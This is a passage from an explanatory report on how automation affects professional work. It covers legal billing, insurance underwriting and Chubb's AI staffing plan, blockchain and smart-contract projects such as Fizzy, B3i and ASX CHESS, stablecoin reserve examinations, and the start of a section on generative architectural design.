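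If a lawyer spent four hours bringing the agent's draft up to standard, the hourly bill would be about $1,400, two thirds less than before. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, a lawyer who charges by the hour may bill only for the hours actually worked. If the firm instead charged a fixed $3,000, the client would still save $1,400 and the firm would earn $750 an hour. Both sides would gain from the fixed fee, but hourly billing has survived partly because neither can predict how long a lawsuit will take. The guidance also warns that a fixed fee may become unreasonable if AI has removed most of the work behind it.

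Clients are starting to ask law firms for a share of their savings from AI. Pasternak (2026), in *New Research*, reports a survey of 300 people in companies' legal departments, who see outside firms passing on some of these savings and are preparing to change how they pay for legal work. Everlaw, which published the survey, sells AI software for document review, so it has an interest in that result. Legal departments can also stop sending the work out. A company lawyer who can review a contract with AI in an hour has little reason to pay an outside firm for four hours, and the firm's junior lawyers lose that work however the firm bills.

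## Insurance underwriting

An insurance underwriter decides whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price. The terms include how much the policy can pay out, what it excludes and how much of each loss the customer must bear. An underwriter has to wait for claims to find out whether a model's price was right, whereas a lawyer can check a model's contract review by rereading the contract. Claims take years to arrive for some kinds of liability insurance, and in the meantime an insurer that charges too little looks successful because cheap policies sell well.

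According to BLS's *Insurance Underwriters*, most underwriters specialise in health, life, or property and casualty insurance, which covers things like cars, buildings and liability for injuries. They typically enter an applicant's details into a program that recommends a premium and an amount of cover, then decide whether to follow the recommendation. They usually follow it for car insurance, but rely more on their own analysis for workers' compensation, which pays employees who are hurt on the job.

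Underwriting software has three layers, which insurers added at different times. Rule-based software applies the insurer's written criteria, and statistical pricing models estimate what a customer will cost. Generative AI, the newest layer, reads the documents. Car insurance needs little generative AI because applicants type the facts into a form.

### A car policy

Suppose a 22-year-old in Ohio asks for a quote on an insurer's website. She enters details about her car, address and driving history, and the insurer's system checks her answers against outside databases of driving records and past claims.

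Rule-based software then compares the result with the insurer's criteria. It might reject anyone with a recent drink-driving conviction, refer applications for cars worth more than $100,000 to a person, and accept everyone else. Underwriters used to look up such criteria in a manual. The software took over that task and the decisions that the manual settled. People still write the rules and decide the cases that the rules don't cover.

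Actuaries build the pricing model that sets the premium, using claims records to estimate how often customers claim and how much each claim costs. If the average driver has a 5% chance of a claim in a year and the average claim costs $6,000, the expected cost is $300. For a driver whose age group costs 1.8 times the average and whose district costs 1.2 times the average, the expected cost is $300 × 1.8 × 1.2 = $648. If the insurer needs 30% of the premium for expenses and profit, it charges $648 ÷ 0.7, or about $926.

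In mass-market insurance, pricing models shifted most of the discretion over individual prices from underwriters to actuaries, whose median pay in the United States was $130,000 in 2025, against $81,370 for underwriters. But these models need data on many similar customers. An insurer with 50,000 young drivers can estimate the effect of age on risk well, while one with a dozen furniture factories has too few to estimate their risk reliably.

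The driver accepts the price and pays, and the system issues her policy. No underwriter has seen her application.

### A factory policy

Suppose the furniture maker with 30 employees from the accounting example wants fire, liability and workers' compensation cover. Its broker emails an insurer a 60-page submission containing an application form, a list of buildings, a fire inspection report and five years of past claims.

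1. **Intake.** Someone has to register the submission, check that no other broker has already sent it, and type the details into the underwriting system. Generative AI can do nearly all of this, even when every broker uses a different layout.

2. **Triage.** Rule-based software checks whether the insurer wants woodworking businesses at all. A model may also rank the submission by how likely it is to become a profitable policy, so that underwriters start with the best ones.

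3. **Reading.** The application form states that the factory's operations haven't changed in five years. The broker's email mentions in passing that the company installed a spray booth for lacquer in the spring. Lacquer vapour burns easily, so the booth may matter more than anything on the form. A tool that only copies the form into the system will record "no change". A good current model that compares all the documents should notice the contradiction.

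4. **Questions.** The underwriter asks whether the booth has its own sprinklers and ventilation. A model can draft the email, but she may also want an engineer to visit, or go herself.

5. **Price and terms.** The pricing model suggests $40,000 a year, based mostly on factories without spray booths. She raises this to $46,000, makes the company bear the first $25,000 of any loss, and requires it to clean the booth's ducts every month.

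6. **Authority.** Her employer lets her commit up to $5 million on one building. The factory is worth $8 million, so a senior colleague has to approve the policy.

7. **Issue.** The broker bargains the price down to $44,000, and the system produces the policy. Someone should check that it contains the condition about the ducts, because the insurer can't enforce a condition that it left out.

Generative AI does the typing, the sorting and much of the first reading in insurance underwriting. The underwriter still has to decide how much a factory's spray booth adds to the premium. A current model could probably suggest a sensible figure, and an insurer could technically accept it automatically. But the insurer would need several years of fire records from many factories to find out whether the model's prices were sound.

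Life insurers have excellent statistics drawn from millions of people, but a single applicant's medical records may run to hundreds of pages. A language model can summarise them in minutes. If the summary leaves out an abnormal biopsy, though, the insurer may charge too little for 30 years, since it usually can't raise the premium on a fixed-term policy after issuing it.

### How many hours software saves

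Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 applications a month and its underwriters spend an average of 30 minutes on each, or 500 hours in all. It then buys software that decides 600 of them without a person. The remaining 400 are harder and take 45 minutes each, so the underwriters still have 300 hours of work. The software makes 60% of the decisions but reduces the underwriters' hours by only 40%.

The 400 hard applications may always have taken 45 minutes each, or 300 hours in total. In that case, the 600 easy ones must have taken 20 minutes each, and automating them saved the insurer 200 hours. Buying more software of the same kind will save less and less time, since the rules can't settle the remaining cases.

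Generative AI can reduce the time underwriters spend on hard cases. If it does the intake and first reading, cutting the time per case from 45 minutes to 30, the 400 hard cases take 200 hours instead of 300. Without deciding any applications, it would save 100 hours, half as many as a tool that decides 600 of them.

How an insurer uses the time saved by reading submissions faster depends on how much business is waiting. Commercial insurers often fail to answer brokers' submissions because their underwriters are busy, so faster reading may lead to more quotes instead of fewer underwriters. At 30 minutes each, underwriters could handle 1,000 hard cases in 500 hours. An insurer that receives only 400 would have no use for the extra capacity if its market isn't growing.

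Underwriters also learned the job on the easy cases, so automating those cases removes training work. BLS describes new underwriters working on basic applications under supervision for up to a year before moving on to complex ones. Accounting firms have the same problem with juniors who learn on monthly closes, but underwriting has had it for longer, at least in car insurance.

### Measured results

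Human underwriters are less consistent than their employers think. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurer that asked several of its underwriters to price the same cases independently. The typical difference between two underwriters' premiums was 55% of their average, while executives had expected about 10%. If one underwriter quoted a premium of $40,000, another might well have quoted $70,000 for the same case.

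Software gives similar answers to similar cases. But an inconsistent team overprices some policies and underprices others, so some of its errors cancel out across a portfolio. If a model underestimates the risk of spray booths, the insurer will undercharge every factory that has one. Competitors with more accurate prices will charge those factories more, so the insurer will end up covering more of them.

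The best evidence that models can improve underwriting comes from life insurance, where insurers have decades of records of who died. At the American insurer MassMutual, Marc Maier and colleagues (2020) built a model that scores applicants' risk of death. They reported that it outperformed traditional underwriting by 6%, measured by claims. The researchers were evaluating their own system, but deaths are hard to misreport. Their model is statistical, so the result doesn't show that language models judge risks well.

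Most of the evidence on generative AI consists of insurers' statements about speed. The chief executive of AIG, a large American insurer, said in 2025 that early use of Claude had made reviewing business more than five times faster and had raised the accuracy of the data from 75% to over 90%. Anthropic published the figures to promote its product. The 75% starting point suggests that about a quarter of the data was wrong or missing under the old process.

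Coverager's *Chubb lays out digital transformation plan* reports that Chubb, one of the world's largest property and casualty insurers, has cut the time it takes to process submissions and prepare them for underwriters from days to hours in some markets. This helps brokers, who often place business with the first insurer to respond. It is weak evidence of labour savings, because a submission that took three days may have spent nearly all of that time in a queue.

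None of these generative AI results covers the claims later made on the policies. Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial with underwriters like the ones with law students and patent lawyers, although insurers could easily do so by sending similar submissions to underwriters with and without the tool. They could measure the effect on speed within weeks, but the effect on claims would take several years to measure.

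### Who may decide, and what the law restricts

Underwriters need no licence, and BLS mentions only voluntary certificates, which employers may expect. An underwriter's authority to sign off comes from her employer, as with the factory's $5 million limit, and the employer can give the same authority to a program. The insurer does need a licence, and its regulator holds it responsible for the decision whether a person or a program made it. The law therefore does little to protect underwriters' jobs. It mainly limits which information insurers may use and sets rules for how they treat the people they assess.

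In the United States, insurers' use of AI is regulated largely by the states. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half of the states have since issued it in some form. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing their AI systems, test for errors and unfair discrimination, and supervise their model and data vendors. The bulletin is mostly guidance on how existing insurance law applies to AI.

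A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other protected characteristics. The state's detailed rules have covered life insurers since November 2023 and private car and health insurers since October 2025. New York's insurance regulator told insurers in July 2024 to check that their AI and outside data do not act as stand-ins for protected characteristics. A postcode, for instance, can reveal a good deal about race even if the model receives no data on race.

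Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an insurer that refuses an applicant or charges her more because of a credit report must tell her so. Since 2014, the Affordable Care Act has banned insurers that sell health coverage to individuals and small employers from refusing people or charging them more because of illness. That law probably removed more underwriting work from this market than any software did.

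The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if insurers use them to assess risks or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Insurers that use these systems must keep logs, have people who can understand and overrule the systems, and assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

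Car and commercial insurance are not on the high-risk list, so the factory's insurer could automate the whole process without meeting these requirements. The Act also treats the three layers of software differently. It exempts simple rule-based underwriting because it doesn't count a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. A language model that reads medical records to assess an applicant is clearly covered. Insurers have argued that ordinary pricing regressions, which they used for decades before anyone called them AI, should be exempt as well.

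The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers more kinds of insurance than the AI Act and generally lets people ask for human review of important decisions made by a computer alone. An insurer can meet this duty with a small complaints team. The AI Act's human oversight requirement doesn't mean a person must decide each case either. Both laws preserve some work for people, but far less than a rule that an underwriter must sign every policy would.

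### Chubb's plan

Araullo (2025), in *Chubb to cut up to 20% of workforce in ‘radical’ AI drive*, reports that Chubb wants to automate 85% of its major underwriting and claims processes and cut its staff by up to 20% within three to four years. The insurer presented these targets to investors on 8 December 2025 as "radical automation goals". It had about 43,000 employees at the time, so the cuts could amount to about 8,600 jobs.

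The 85% and the 20% can be reconciled because a process can be automated even if people still make the final decision. If intake, triage and policy issue ran without staff and an underwriter still priced every factory, most steps would be automated but much of the skilled work would remain. The presentation lists "underwriting administration and support" among the affected areas, along with claims, sales and finance, which suggests that Chubb expects to cut assistants before underwriters.

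Chubb also intends to grow. Its net premiums rose by 6.6% in 2025. If they kept rising at that rate for four years while staff fell by 20%, premiums per employee would rise by about 60%. Some of that increase would come from higher prices, but the plan still implies a larger increase in how much business each employee handles than the staff cut alone would.

In *Letter to Shareholders 2025*, published in March 2026, Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, repeated that the company would reduce its staff "significantly". He expects AI to replace people entirely in some businesses and support them in others, and says much of the reduction will come from normal turnover. To cut its staff by 20% in four years, Chubb has to shrink by about 5.4% a year. If 10% of its employees left each year, it could do this by replacing slightly fewer than half of them. To finish in three years, it could replace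 only a little more than a quarter.

Coverager mentions a hiring freeze, instead of broad layoffs, as one possible path. A company that cuts staff this way makes few headlines, and the people who lose out are mostly those who would have applied for jobs it never advertises. Coverager also notes that Chubb's engineering department has grown by 14% to more than 3,500 engineers, according to LinkedIn data. Recamara reports in *Chubb CEO signals significant workforce reductions as AI strategy accelerates* that the company will keep hiring in engineering and analytics.

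The published headcount has not yet fallen. A press release dated 19 February (Chubb, 2026) gave it as about 45,000, as did Greenberg's letter a few weeks later. That is 2,000 more than the figure when the plan came out, though rounding, acquisitions or different counting dates could explain the difference. Chubb's website still gave about 45,000 later in 2026, but companies don't always keep their websites up to date. The 2026 annual report should provide the first proper test of whether the headcount is falling.

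The 2025 accounts show no sign of large layoffs either. Greenberg's letter lists $78 million for severance and integrating acquired businesses, up from $39 million in 2024. Even if all of it had been severance, at $50,000 a person it would have paid for about 1,560 departures, or 3.5% of the staff.

Chubb expects its plan to cut its combined ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims and expenses, by about 1.5 points, or $1.50 per $100 of premium. The ratio was 85.7% in 2025, already 4.1 points below the 89.8% average of six American competitors. If automated underwriting raised claims by $1.50 per $100 of premium, it would cancel the saving. Insurers therefore have good reason to automate paperwork quickly and hard decisions slowly, as Chubb seems to be doing.

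### Other companies' cuts

| Company | Announced | Planned cut | Share of staff | Work affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chubb | December 2025 | About 8,600 jobs in three to four years | Up to 20% | Claims, underwriting support, sales, finance |
| Allianz Partners | Late 2025 | 1,500 to 1,800 jobs in 12 to 18 months | 6.6% to 8% | Customer service and claims in travel insurance |
| Acrisure | May 2026 | 2,250 jobs by the end of 2027 | About 11% | Mostly American operations |

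Allianz Partners, the travel insurance arm of the German insurer Allianz, plans smaller job cuts than Chubb but over a much shorter period, so staff turnover is less likely to cover them. Claims for delayed flights and lost suitcases are small and standard, which makes travel insurance more like car insurance than factory insurance.

Green (2026), in *AI is cutting insurance jobs*, finds that the industry is automating its back office (claims processing, accounting and the standard reports that insurers must file with state regulators) before underwriting. Green reports that Acrisure, an insurance broker rather than an insurer, cut 400 accounting and back-office jobs in October 2025 and made further cuts later, citing automation both times.

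These are mostly plans and the companies' own explanations for them. Attributing job cuts to AI makes an insurer sound more modern to its shareholders than attributing them to high costs. Snape (2026), in *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?*, notes that cuts in the industry are intensifying, although it is unclear whether the money insurers have moved into technology is producing the expected results. In a McKinsey survey of businesses in general, reported by PropertyCasualty360 in December 2025, about 88% used AI for at least one job function but only about 7% had fully scaled it across the organisation.

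### Underwriters' jobs

American figures show little displacement of insurance underwriters so far. BLS counted 125,600 underwriters in 2025 and projects 120,800 in 2035, a fall of about 4%. It attributes the decline to automated underwriting software and expects insurers to automate more decisions as the software improves. The projected fall is about 480 jobs a year, against 6,800 expected openings, so it needn't involve any dismissals, as with bookkeeping clerks.

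BLS also cited automated software in 2012, when it projected that the occupation would shrink by 6% over ten years. The number of underwriters rose instead, even though they ranked near the top of the 2013 automation forecast. Changes in BLS's methods may account for part of the rise, but there is no sign of the expected decline. Software took over routine car insurance during those years, but insurers still needed people for the growing amount of business that software couldn't decide.

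That history is less reassuring than it seems, because earlier software couldn't interpret free text. Rule-based programs and pricing models processed applications that arrived as structured data, while people read the 60-page submissions. Language models now do much of that reading, so a 4% fall looks too small if insurers other than Chubb adopt similar plans. BLS assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, but almost all earlier underwriting software left complex cases to people.

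Chubb's headcount is weak evidence about underwriters, because they are a small part of an insurer's staff and many work elsewhere. According to the BLS, 24% of American underwriters work in insurance agencies and brokerages. Some of these firms are managing general agents, which accept risks on behalf of insurers for a commission. Greenberg thinks most insurers who rely on them are making a mistake, since an agent who earns commission on volume has a reason to accept bad risks. The same objection would apply to an AI underwriter if its owner judged it by how many policies it issued.

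## Blockchain records and smart contracts

Accountants, lawyers and insurance staff spend much of their time comparing records that different organisations keep. An accountant matches a company's ledger to its bank statement, and a broker checks that an insurer's policy has the agreed wording. If both sides shared one record that neither could secretly alter, much of this checking would be unnecessary. In the late 2010s many companies hoped that blockchains would provide that record, and some people expected auditors and notaries to become redundant.

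### How a shared ledger records a payment

A furniture maker might pay its timber supplier $5,000 in stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of money, usually a dollar each.

1. The furniture maker's software writes an instruction to move 5,000 tokens from its address (roughly, an account number) to the supplier's. It signs the instruction with a private key, a secret number that only the furniture maker should have.
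2. The software sends the instruction to the computers that keep the ledger. Each one checks that the signature matches the address and that the address holds at least 5,000 tokens.
3. One computer groups this payment with others into a block. It adds a hash of the previous block, a short code that changes completely if anything in that block changes.
4. The other computers check the new block and, if it follows the rules, add it to their own copies.

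If a dishonest bookkeeper changes the 5,000 to 500 in one copy, the hash of that block no longer matches the hash stored in the next block. To hide this, he has to rebuild every later block and get the other computers to accept his version.

Rewriting past Bitcoin records is expensive because each block takes a great deal of computation. If an attacker has a share *q* of the network's computing power, below one half, and is *z* blocks behind, the chance of catching up is (*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) to the power *z*. For an attacker six blocks behind, that is (1/9)⁶, or about one in 531,000, with 10% of the power and about 9% with 40%. An attacker with more than half the power is certain to catch up eventually. Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, relies on deposits that validators, who check its blocks, lose if they back conflicting versions.

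People can still overrule a blockchain if enough of them agree. In 2016 an attacker used a bug in a smart contract on Ethereum to take about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency. Most of the network then adopted a software change that moved the money back. Companies that share a private ledger can do this more easily because there may be only a dozen of them.

### How a smart contract pays a claim

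In September 2017 the French insurer AXA launched Fizzy, a flight-delay policy that first covered flights between Paris and the United States. According to the Law Gazette, AXA recorded each policy on Ethereum and linked it to air traffic databases, so that a delay of more than two hours triggered the compensation. A simplified policy of this kind, with a $20 premium and a $200 payout, would work as follows:

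1. A passenger enters her flight number and date and pays $20. The smart contract stores the flight, the two-hour limit, the payout and her address.
2. The insurer deposits money in the contract. If 100 passengers on one flight buy the policy, it needs $20,000, because they will all be late together.
3. When the flight arrives, an oracle, which is a service that supplies outside data, posts the arrival time to the blockchain. The contract can't look the time up on a website, because every computer that runs it must work from identical data.
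4. The contract subtracts the scheduled time from the actual one. If the delay is 121 minutes it sends her $200, and if it is 119 minutes it sends nothing.

No claims handler reads a form or checks a boarding pass. People still set the price. If 4% of flights are more than two hours late, the expected payout on each policy sold for $20 is $8.

The weak point is the third step. The computers can confirm that the oracle sent the arrival time, but not that the time is correct, and they keep it on the ledger either way. A simple difference in definition can cause an error. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that, for compensation under EU law, a flight arrives when a door opens. If a plane lands 115 minutes late and then waits ten minutes for a gate, a contract that uses landing times pays nothing, although the passengers got out 125 minutes late. Taking the middle value from several oracles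 protects against one faulty feed, but not against this error if they all report landing times.

AXA's climate business sells larger policies of the same kind, known as parametric insurance, which pay when a measurement such as wind speed passes an agreed level. Artificial Lawyer's *AXA Scraps Fizzy Insurance Smart Contract…But Still Interested in the Tech* (2020) quotes its argument that such policies need skilled people to design them but no appraisers or attorneys to resolve claims, and that coverage disputes are "not an issue". The measurement does settle the payout, but the insurer saves the cost of an appraiser by leaving the customer with the risk that the measurement doesn't match the damage. If a storm wrecks a warehouse while the nearest weather station records a wind just below that level, the owner gets nothing.

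Most claims don't depend on a single public measurement. After a fire in a furniture factory, the insurer has to find out how it started, whether the company cleaned the spray booth's ducts as the policy required, and what the damage will cost to repair. A smart contract could pay the claim once somebody had answered those questions, but payment is a small part of the claims handler's job.

### What a ledger can settle in an audit

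Auditors check whether a company's records match reality, as well as whether anyone has altered them. People who claim that blockchains will replace auditors assume that the job is mainly the second check. The table applies four standard audit questions to a company's bitcoin, which exists only on a ledger, and to a warehouse of furniture that the company has recorded on a ledger.

| Auditor's question | Ten bitcoin | A warehouse of furniture |
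|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Yes, anyone can see the balance | Someone has to visit and count |
| Is the record complete? | The company may have other addresses, or debts that aren't on the ledger | The company may have left items off the list |
| Does the company own it? | The ledger shows which key controls the coins, but not who else has the key or whether the company borrowed them | The company may have pledged the furniture to a lender |
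| Is the value right? | The ledger gives the quantity and an exchange gives the price | It depends on what the furniture will sell for |

An auditor can fully answer only one of the eight questions from the ledger. The ledger can partly establish ownership of bitcoin, since an auditor can ask the company to prove it has the key by signing a message with it. Completeness is the most dangerous gap. The crypto exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, kept much of its customers' money in coins on public ledgers but recorded what it owed them in an ordinary database. FTX turned out to be about $8 billion short.

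A better argument for blockchains is that both parties to a sale could sign the same entry. An auditor who now traces 60 invoices to orders and payments would have much less to trace, which would remove a good deal of junior audit work. A company that wanted to invent a sale would need a customer willing to sign for it, though it could still inflate its sales by trading with a friendly firm. The system would work only if nearly all of a company's customers and suppliers used the ledger.

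Accounting would also still require judgement. In the example of the $12,000 software subscription, a blockchain would prove that the company paid on a given day, but not that $11,000 of the payment was a prepayment.

### Notaries and land records

Blockchain records can't do the main work of notaries, though notaries seem even more exposed than auditors because people think of them as witnesses to documents. A blockchain can prove that a document existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since. American notaries mostly check identity and watch people sign, and a private key can't replace even that, because anyone who holds the key can sign with it. In France, Germany and Italy, a notary is a trained lawyer who must also make sure that the parties understand the deed and are signing freely.

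A property lawyer traces who has owned a house and what debts are secured on it. A complete digital register makes this quick, with or without a blockchain. The lawyer also looks for problems that may not be on the register, such as a tenant with a right to stay or an extension that the owner built without permission. A smart contract could take over another task, holding the buyer's money until the register shows the buyer as the owner.

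Sweden's land registry tested a blockchain system with the start-up ChromaWay between 2016 and 2018 that let the buyer, seller and banks follow and sign each stage of a property sale. The test worked, but Swedish law didn't accept electronic signatures on these sales, and the registry didn't adopt the system.

Since 2017, Georgia's land registry has published hashes of title certificates on the Bitcoin blockchain, covering more than a million titles by 2018. If a corrupt official alters a certificate, its hash will no longer match the published one. This helps detect tampering, but a certificate that was false when an official entered it also gets a valid hash, and registry staff still decide who owns the land.

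Even if a blockchain became the official land register, the registry would still need the power to override it. If a thief stole a homeowner's private key and transferred the house to himself, a court would order the registry to return the house to the homeowner. Because the registry could change the record, owners would have to trust it much as they do now.

### Why large projects closed

AXA withdrew Fizzy, its flight-delay insurance, at the end of 2019. It told Artificial Lawyer that there was too little demand and that it hadn't found the right way to sell the product, so the payout mechanism was apparently not the problem. Insurance Times' *AXA is the latest entrant into the flight delay market* notes that Chubb had announced an automated flight-delay product with the reinsurer Swiss Re a week before Fizzy's launch. An insurer can run the same program on its own server, where it is easier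 to correct.

Other projects needed competitors to join and change how they worked. B3i began in 2016, when five insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) set out to put reinsurance contracts on a shared ledger. It had more than 20 backers by 2020 and filed for insolvency in July 2022 after it failed to raise more money. John Dacey, Swiss Re's finance chief, told Insurance Journal (2022) that demand had been too low. Christian Mumenthaler, Swiss Re's chief executive, thought the project should have started with the original insurance policies instead of reinsurance. He thought real savings would require a smart contract from the moment an insurer sold a policy, and for that every insurer would have to replace its IT systems.

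Supporters of B3i often cited the World Trade Center, whose insurers had agreed to cover it but had not finished the paperwork when the planes hit on 11 September 2001. Years of litigation followed, partly over which wording applied. A shared record of what each insurer had accepted would have helped, though an ordinary database would have worked as well as a blockchain.

TradeLens, which IBM and Maersk launched in August 2018 to share shipping documents, ended in much the same way. Maersk (2022) announced its closure in November 2022, saying the platform was viable but the industry-wide collaboration it depended on had not come about. Maersk's rivals had been asked to put their data on a platform that a competitor helped run.

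The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) didn't need its competitors' consent because it already ran CHESS, the country's system for clearing and settling share trades. It started work on a distributed-ledger replacement in 2016–17 and planned to switch over in April 2023. In November 2022 it paused the project and wrote off A$245–255 million.

Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) found that the distributed design slowed the system down. Each transaction had to travel from a client's computer to the ledger and back. The design relied on processing transactions in parallel, but when many changed the same holding at once, the system had to process them one after another. Developers had delivered 63% of the software for testing, but planned redesigns would affect about 45% of that, leaving roughly 35% of the whole finished and unaffected.

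Accenture also questioned the need for a consensus layer, the software that lets the computers agree on each entry. ASX was the central operator and already guaranteed the data, so its users gained little from running all the business rules on a ledger. Poor management played a part too, as ASX and its supplier, Digital Asset, had different views of the project's progress.

The exchange had told investors in February 2022 that the project was "progressing well". It admitted in 2026 that this was misleading, and a court fined it A$20.5 million, according to *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026) by ASIC, Australia's market regulator. In November 2023, ASX had announced a new replacement in two parts, which uses a cloud-hosted product from the Indian IT company TCS. The first part, which handles clearing, went live on 20 April 2026. FX News Group's *ASX confirms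 Release 1 of CHESS Project ready to provide clearing services* (2026) puts the cost of that part at around A$125 million, about half the earlier write-off. The settlement part is not yet live.

### What works now

Blockchains have done best with assets that exist on the ledger and have one issuer behind them, such as stablecoins. The value of stablecoins in circulation passed $300 billion in October 2025. A user needs only a wallet and someone willing to accept the tokens, so no industry has to change its systems first.

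Tokenised securities are ordinary investments whose ownership a blockchain records. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, launched a tokenised fund of cash and US government debt in 2024, and the fund's assets passed $2 billion in 2025. In December 2025 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cleared the way for the central depository for American securities to offer tokenised versions of some of its holdings. Tokenised securities can make transfers faster and let investors trade at any hour, but they don't remove the professions involved. BlackRock's fund, for example, has a bank to hold its assets and an accounting firm to audit it.

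### Monthly examinations of stablecoins

Stablecoins are recorded on a blockchain, but accountants are still needed to check the reserves behind them. Under the GENIUS Act, which became American law on 18 July 2025, an issuer must hold at least one dollar of safe assets, such as bank deposits and short-term Treasury bills, for each dollar of stablecoins (Congressional Research Service, *Stablecoin Legislation*, 2026). Every month it must publish the number of tokens outstanding and the composition of its reserves. Its chief executive and finance chief certify the report, and a registered accounting firm examines it.

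Anyone can count most of the tokens on the public ledger, but the assets backing them are in banks and custody accounts. An accountant has to confirm those reserves there, much as auditors did before blockchains.

An examination covers less than a full audit. Johanns (2025), in *What Does the GENIUS Act Require of Accountants?*, explains that the accountant reports on whether management's statement about the reserves is fair, not on the company's financial statements. The Act requires annual audits only from issuers that have more than $50 billion in stablecoins and don't already report to the SEC. Johanns also points out a gap in supervision, since the accounting firms must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the Board says it has no authority to inspect reports on reserves.

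The main stablecoin rules take effect on 18 January 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, estimated in its March proposal (Federal Register, 2026) that 29 issuers would come under its rules. At one examination per issuer each month, that makes 348 a year. They would occupy about 39 full-time accountants if each took 200 hours, or about 190 if each took 1,000 hours. The United States has 1.6 million accountants and auditors.

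Issuers under other regulators will add to the total, as will the internal audits that the OCC's proposal requires. Some of the work is not new, however. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA urges use of its stablecoin criteria in GENIUS Act rulemaking*, issuers already prepare monthly reserve reports using criteria from the American Institute of CPAs, the profession's main body. In February 2026 Tether, the largest stablecoin company, published a Deloitte-reviewed report on the reserves of its new American stablecoin. The Act therefore creates work for accountants, and probably well-paid work at a few firms, but far too little to show up in employment figures.

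### Electronic invoices do it without a blockchain

Governments have automated more record-checking than blockchain companies have, using ordinary databases. Since January 2019, most Italian businesses have had to invoice one another through the tax authority's system. The seller submits a structured file instead of a PDF. The system checks that the tax numbers exist, the tax matches the rate and amount, and the invoice is not a duplicate. It rejects faulty files and sends the rest to the buyer.

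The buyer's accounting software can then record the supplier, date, amount and tax without any model reading a page. A structured invoice can also include the start and end dates of a subscription, so software could book the furniture maker's prepayment correctly. The tax authority gets its own copy, which makes it hard for either side to change the invoice later. But like a blockchain, the system can't check whether the supplier delivered the goods, so accountants still have to deal with that.

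Italy's system succeeded, unlike B3i and TradeLens, largely because businesses had to join. Poland introduced a similar system for its largest companies in February 2026 and is extending it to others, and the EU will require digital reporting of cross-border sales between businesses from July 2030. These mandates probably automate more of the work of Europe's bookkeeping clerks than any blockchain does. The United States has no equivalent, so American clerks are more likely to see AI software read their employers' PDFs.

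### Jobs and blockchains

No well-known study measures how many jobs blockchains have displaced. There is little to measure, because Fizzy and B3i closed before they could replace many people, and ASX kept its old system running throughout. Stablecoins have mostly added a new kind of payment, and any effect on banks' back offices would be hard to separate from that of other software. The Geneva Association (2023), an insurers' think tank, concluded from case studies that the potential benefits of blockchain in insurance had "not yet been fully realised".

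BLS expects AI and blockchain to automate some routine accounting without reducing demand for accountants, but it gives no separate estimate for blockchain.

Claims staff in travel insurance are probably the most exposed to the kind of automation that smart contracts were meant to bring, and some are now losing their jobs. But AXA stopped selling Fizzy, its smart-contract insurance for flight delays, years ago, and Allianz Partners, which is cutting claims jobs, is turning to AI instead.

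## Architecture and generative design

An architect's drawings for a mid-sized building may fill several hundred sheets, which have to agree with one another, with the written specifications and with the law. A blockchain record of the drawings couldn't prevent contradictions, because these arise while people are still drawing. Software that drew the sheets and kept them consistent would take over a large part of the architect's job.

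### From the brief to the building site

| Stage | What the architect does | What software can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client brief | Finds out what the client needs and can afford | Summarises meetings, drafts the brief | Clients who haven't decided |
| Concept | Proposes a shape, a layout and a look | Makes pictures in seconds, searches layouts | Pictures of things nobody could build |
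| Developed design | Settles structure, materials, pipes and wiring with engineers | Estimates energy use, finds ducts that run through beams | Trade-offs between specialists |
| Construction drawings | Draws each part to size, writes specifications | Draws repetitive details, drafts specifications | Sheets that contradict each other |
| Code checks | Compares the design with building, fire and access rules | Checks measurable rules, finds the relevant clauses | Rules that need interpretation |
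| Permits | Submits the drawings, answers officials' questions | Fills in forms, drafts replies | Officials' discretion |
| Site visits | Checks that the builder follows the drawings | Compares photographs with the design | Somebody has to be there |

Generated images of buildings, which get most of the attention, belong to concept design, one of the lower-paid stages of an architect's work. An old American rule of thumb splits the fee into about 15% for concept design, 20% for developed design, 40% for construction drawings, 5% for help in choosing a builder, and 20% for work during construction. If hours follow fees, halving the time for concept design would save 7.5 hours in every 100, and halving the time for construction drawings would save 20. Most of those 20 hours would come from the work of interns and drafters, who do much of the drawing.

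### How generative design works

Generative design is a search through many versions of a building. Suppose a client wants a four-storey office block with windows on all sides, and the goals are plenty of rentable floor area and daylight.

1. The architect describes the building by adjustable numbers. Here two are enough, the length and the depth.
2. She sets limits. The plot has room for a building of 40 by 30 metres, and the client needs at least 2,000 square metres.
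3. The software scores each option. Floor area is length × depth × 4. For daylight it uses the share of the floor that lies within 6 metres of a window.
4. It keeps the options with the best scores, changes their numbers slightly, and scores the new versions.
5. It presents the best set, often called the Pareto front. An option belongs to this set if no other option is at least as good on both goals and better on one.

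The first round might produce these six options.

| Option | Length × depth | Floor area | Daylit share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 × 12 m | 1,920 m² | 100% | Too small |
| B | 40 × 15 m | 2,400 m² | 86% | In the best set |
| C | 30 × 20 m | 2,400 m² | 76% | B beats it |
| D | 40 × 20 m | 3,200 m² | 72% | In the best set |
| E | 30 × 30 m | 3,600 m² | 64% | In the best set for now |
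| F | 40 × 30 m | 4,800 m² | 58% | In the best set |

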